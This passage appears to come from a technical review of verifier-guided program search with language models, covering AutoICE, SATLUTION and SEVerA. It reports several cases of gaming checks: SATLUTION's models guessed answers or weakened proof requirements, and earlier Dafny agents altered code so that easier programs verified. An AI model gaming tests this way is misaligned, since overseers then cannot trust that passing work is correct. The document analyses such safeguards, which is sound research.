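2. If a program scores 2, the search returns it and stops.
3. Otherwise, the two fittest programs move unchanged into the next generation.
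4. The system draws two parents at random from the fittest programs. The model sees the request, both programs and Frama-C's reports on them. It improves the first parent with ideas from the second, and then the second with ideas from the first.
5. Each child has a 50% chance of mutation, in which the model revises it after reading its reports.
6. After four children, the new generation of six programs is complete, and the search returns to step 2. It gives up after five generations.

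A full run takes about 40 calls to the model, 10 for the first population and 30 for the rest. It creates 25 programs, far fewer than Katz and Peled's runs, and revises about 10 of them.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the largest element of an array. The first parent passes the front end but not the proof. Its loop invariant is that the counter i is below the array's length n, which is false when the loop ends, and it lacks the precondition n > 0. The second parent gets both right but fails the front end because it uses `-->` instead of ACSL's `==>` for "implies" and a predicate that doesn't exist. Each child combines the correct parts of both parents, and both children score 2. Exchanging random subtrees would be very unlikely to make these repairs, because they change several separate places at once.

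Luo and colleagues tested ten models on 68 problems from two collections, FM-ALPACA (56) and FM-BENCH (12). They also wrote a short version of each request that describes what the function does but leaves out conditions and invariants. One baseline was a single attempt. Another was a repair loop, in which the model revises one program after reading the verifier's messages, with the same limit on calls. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a proof for the short requests in FM-BENCH, with five runs per problem:

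| Model | Single attempt | Repair loop | AutoICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 3.3% | 11.7% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 65.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |

The DeepSeek-R1 result highlighted in the paper's abstract is a difference of 14 runs out of 60, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference is a single run. On the full requests in FM-ALPACA, Gemini reached 90.4% with AutoICE and 85.4% with the repair loop. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned on FM-ALPACA never exceeded 7.1%, even on those problems.

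With Gemini, evolution seems to have contributed little to AutoICE's results. The system averaged 9.85 calls per FM-ALPACA problem, although a failed run takes about 40. The successful runs must therefore have averaged about seven calls, fewer than the ten needed for the first population, so many of them found a proof before any crossover or mutation.

The ablations used Qwen3 32B on the full requests in FM-BENCH:

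| Version | Runs ending in a proof |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 75.0% |
| Without mutation | 61.7% |
| Same prompt for all initial programs | 60.0% |
| Without crossover | 51.7% |
| First population only | 25.0% |
| First population only, code and annotations in one call | 10.0% |

The drop from 75% to 25% overstates the value of evolution, because the first population also gets no verifier messages and only a quarter of the calls. The repair loop is a fairer control because it gets the verifier messages and the full number of calls. AutoICE's average lead over it across all models was about six percentage points.

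### How a three-valued score can be enough

Katz and Peled's search would have had a flat fitness landscape if it had scored only complete successes. AutoICE's score is almost as coarse, since a program with one unproved obligation and a program with ten both score 1. Once every program in the population passes the front end, which is common with strong models, selection is effectively random.

The search can still progress because most of the information reaches the model through the reports. In another of Luo and colleagues' examples, the report shows that the provers timed out on the array function's postcondition. The model identifies the loop invariant as too weak and strengthens it, much as Tan's model did for the same task. The score alone could not have shown where the proof failed, and it mainly keeps programs with broken syntax from becoming parents.

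Luo and colleagues did not test AutoICE without the reports or with random selection, so their results don't separate the effect of the reports from that of selection. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a study of numerical methods, supports the value of feedback in general. Its verifier accepted 55.0% of programs from a model that received full measurements of earlier attempts, compared with 13.3% from random search. When the model saw less, it did not significantly beat random search. But after a failure, revising the failed program with its diagnostics worked no better than starting afresh (20 of 42 against 25 of 55). The model may therefore benefit more from knowing what has worked before than from a diagnosis of its latest mistake.

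The plugin reports each proof obligation separately, so a finer score could count the proved ones. This would distinguish nearly finished programs from hopeless ones, but Ma and colleagues' partial credit showed that a trivial program can easily earn most of the points.

### Whether the annotations match the request

In AutoICE, the model writes both the code and the specification, and a run succeeds as soon as Frama-C verifies that they agree. The prompts include an instruction to stay consistent with the request, but Frama-C does not check this because the request is not part of its input. Trivial contracts like those in *Re:Form* could therefore score 2, as could an impossible precondition, which makes any function provable.

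The contract for the largest element is good because it requires the result to be one of the elements, a clause missing from Huang and colleagues' weak contract for the same task. The model also added the precondition n > 0, which forbids callers from passing an empty array, although the request doesn't mention empty arrays. That is a reasonable choice, but the user might have wanted an error code.

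The short requests leave more of these decisions to the model, so the results on them are harder to interpret. The search also stops at the first proof, so it cannot prefer a stronger contract. The 90.4% is therefore the share of programs that meet their own contracts, and the share that do what was requested could be lower. Luo and colleagues could estimate that share by testing the contracts against wrong outputs, as Huang and colleagues did for Dafny.

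### SATLUTION: evolving a program too large to verify

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or reports that none exist. Modern solvers have tens of thousands of lines of highly tuned C, too much for any search to prove correct again after each mutation. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that evolves such solvers and checks their answers instead of their code.

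A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check because the solver must also supply the values, and a checker can insert them into the formula. For "unsatisfiable", the solver must write a proof. For example, the formula (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b) can be proved unsatisfiable in two steps. First, a must be true, because otherwise the first two parts would require b to be both true and false. Second, if a is true, the last two parts also require b to be both true and false, so no solution exists. Finding such steps may take a solver an hour of search, but a checker only has to confirm each one.

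SATLUTION started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model studied the earlier results and planned changes, and another edited the code. The new version then had to pass two stages:

1. It had to compile and run on 115 simple formulas without crashes or obviously wrong answers.
2. It had to solve larger formulas with known answers, while external checkers tested every set of values and every proof.

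Only versions that passed both stages earned a reward for speed, which the system measured on 400 competition formulas. When a version failed, the coding model received the error and tried to repair it.

Optimizing for speed requires this protection because the fastest solver is one that guesses. Yu and colleagues tried 20 cycles without their written starting rules, which forbid guessing and require proofs. Some versions stopped early and predicted "satisfiable", and others weakened the proof requirement. Both are familiar forms of specification hacking. Seven of the 20 cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Yu and colleagues also withheld the competition's official speed score from the models until after cycle 33, because they feared the models would game it.

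After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues ran their three best solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas. The three solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while the competition's gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. Because SATLUTION had never used these formulas, the gain can't come from tuning to them. The comparison somewhat favours SATLUTION, though, if the 2025 results influenced which versions were chosen as the best.

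The work was also less autonomous than the paper's title suggests. Yu and colleagues wrote the checks and the speed measurement themselves. Fully automatic runs often struggled, so the researchers intervened to fix wrong answers and memory errors, and later directed the overall strategy.

### What the checks take and what they save

Before Yu and colleagues added the two stages, they checked answers only at the end of a full speed test, so a faulty version wasted at least an hour and a half and distorted the reward. The whole evolution used about 90,000 hours of processor time, or roughly 1,300 per cycle, so catching bad versions early saves a lot of computation. They put the total cost below $20,000, including about $1,900 for the models.

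Even so, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 formulas, four failed the answer or proof checks, and nine were much slower than before. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. This is strong evidence that those versions are correct, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next formula, so a careful user would still check every answer.

The SAT Competition does the same with human-written solvers. According to its page *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the 2026 Main Track must supply a certificate for every answer. AI-generated solvers have their own sub-tracks under the same rules. The competition's *Output Format* lists formally verified proof checkers, which are small enough to prove correct. A solver that can't justify its answer must report "unknown". In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents that write solvers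 receive the same instruction.

Requiring certificates makes solvers slower and harder to build. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by a research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, reports that a variant with real-time proof checking performed significantly worse in the 2026 competition. That variant also used a different underlying solver, so checking explains only part of the difference. Some techniques don't yet support proofs, and solvers that use them have to enter a separate Experimental Track. Requiring proofs therefore excludes some correct solvers, as an incomplete checker would.

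Generated solvers have particular trouble with proofs. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent built a solver for one kind of SMT problem that handled nearly as many benchmark problems as mature solvers. The hardest part was getting the solver to write proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts, which took significant human guidance and still failed on a number of problems.

### SEVerA: reward inside a proved boundary

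*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evolves agents, which are programs that call language models and other tools. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper describes earlier agents that were meant to add proof annotations to Dafny programs but sometimes changed the program itself, for instance by giving a variable a different starting value, so that an easier program passed verification.

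In SEVerA, the user writes a precondition, a postcondition and a reward. The agent must satisfy the postcondition on every input that meets the precondition, and the reward measures how well the agent does on a set of examples. SEVerA searches for the program with the highest average reward among those that satisfy the conditions. For the annotating agent, the postcondition requires the output to be a valid Dafny program that differs from the input only in its annotations. The reward is 1 if the result verifies and 0 otherwise.

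Verifiers can prove little about a language model with billions of parameters, so SEVerA wraps each model call in a small function with its own contract. The function draws up to five outputs and checks each against the contract. When an output fails, the function passes the violated conditions back to the model. If all five fail, it returns the result of ordinary fallback code that is proven to meet the contract. In the annotating agent, the fallback returns the input program unchanged. A planner model writes these functions and the program around them in a subset of Dafny, and the verifier checks the code using only the contracts. If verification fails, the planner receives the errors and tries again. Verified programs enter a pool, and the inputs on which they scored poorly guide the next proposals.

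A symbolic regression task shows how the separation works. The agent has to recover a formula from noisy data, and the user knows that the result is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for larger x. The planner proposes a·x + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this because a = b = 0 always gives 0, which is below the bounds. The planner then proposes a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, which satisfies both bounds for every allowed a and d. Training can now fit a and d within these ranges without further proof, and it arrives at 1.11·x^0.503, close to the true √(1.23x).

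The boundary can be too strict because the verifier accepts a family only if every member satisfies both bounds. The rejected family includes x + 1, which also satisfies them.

SEVerA's soundness theorem states that any program it returns satisfies the user's postcondition on every input that meets the precondition, whatever the parameters of the models inside it. This holds only if the user's axioms about the library functions are true. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that these functions meet their contracts, always finish and have no side effects, and that Dafny's translation of the program into Python preserves its meaning. The theorem would still apply if the function that compares two Dafny programs overlooked a changed starting value, but the agent could then cheat.

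The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Dafny tasks and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for two customer-service tasks, in which company rules restrict what the agent may do. A Dafny result counts as a success only if the program verifies and its code is unchanged.

| Task | Model alone: success | Violations | SEVerA without the conditions: success | Violations | SEVerA: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
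| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% | 8.1% | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 0% |
| DafnyBench | 68.7% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Retail service | 11.3% | 76.3% | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Airline service | 13.2% | 68.4% | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the construction, so the success rates are more informative. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the conditions, which remove shortcuts and so direct the planner to better strategies. The Dafny results support this, but the airline gain is weaker evidence because it is a rise from 17 to 20 successes in 38 conversations. Without the messages about violated conditions, success on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0% to 88.8%.

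An agent can also satisfy the conditions without being useful. The fallback supplied the final output in 5.1% of cases on HumanEvalDafny and 21.6% on the airline task. The agent must have a fallback, which is easy to write when the postcondition only forbids damage. If the postcondition described the whole task, the fallback would have to solve the task without the model. SEVerA found no program it could verify for two of 35 regression tasks.

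### Score, gate or boundary

The three systems use the checker at different points in the search:

| | AutoICE | SATLUTION | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the checker | Score | Gate before the speed score | Boundary of the search |
| What it checks | The code against its contract | Answers to sample formulas | The code, and model outputs as the agent runs |
| Who writes the specification | The model | People | People, with the planner adding contracts for model calls |
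| What happens to a failed candidate | It can still become a parent | The model repairs it, but it earns no speed reward | The planner sees the errors, but it cannot enter the pool |

A score suits AutoICE because its only goal is proof and it can reuse parts of incorrect programs. In the array example, a program with a fitness of 0 supplied the missing precondition. A score becomes risky when there are two goals. Under a weighted reward like ReaL's, a very fast solver that sometimes guessed could outrank a correct one. SATLUTION's gate prevents that, but it tests solvers on a finite set of formulas, whereas SEVerA's boundary covers all inputs.

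Checking only the final winner would be simpler than checking candidates during the search, but Jain and colleagues found that it can come too late. They searched for the numerical settings of spacecraft controllers, each paired with a certificate that a checker can use to prove its behaviour. In one docking experiment, the search ranked candidates by simulated cost but reserved half the surviving places for certified ones. Every run found new certified designs, whereas no run did without the reserved places. They then tried to certify the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search and succeeded with two. An uncertified controller may still be safe, since the certificates had a fixed form. The search also changed only numbers, not code. Still, a search that ignores provability can evidently produce almost no provable candidates.

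### Proving the code or checking its answers

Program size largely determines which kind of check is practical. AutoICE's functions often have a single loop, and one proof covers every input. But each new loop needs its own invariants, and a change to the code can break the proof. SATLUTION's models changed 12,774 lines of C and C++ over 70 cycles, and a proof would have had to account for all those changes.

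The effort of checking an answer depends on the answer, not on the length of the program that produced it, so a solver can grow by 10,000 lines without any change to its checker. But the user has to check every answer for as long as the program is in use, and may get no answer at all. A solver that always reports "unknown" never gives a wrong answer, so SATLUTION also needs the speed score.

Besides size, it matters whether an answer comes with short evidence that it is correct. Anyone can confirm that a proposed delivery route visits every customer, but confirming that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Some errors also do damage before there is an answer to check, as when an agent issues a refund that the rules forbid. SEVerA therefore checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. It also divides the work by size, using a proof for the short program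 that the planner writes and run-time checks for the huge models that it calls.
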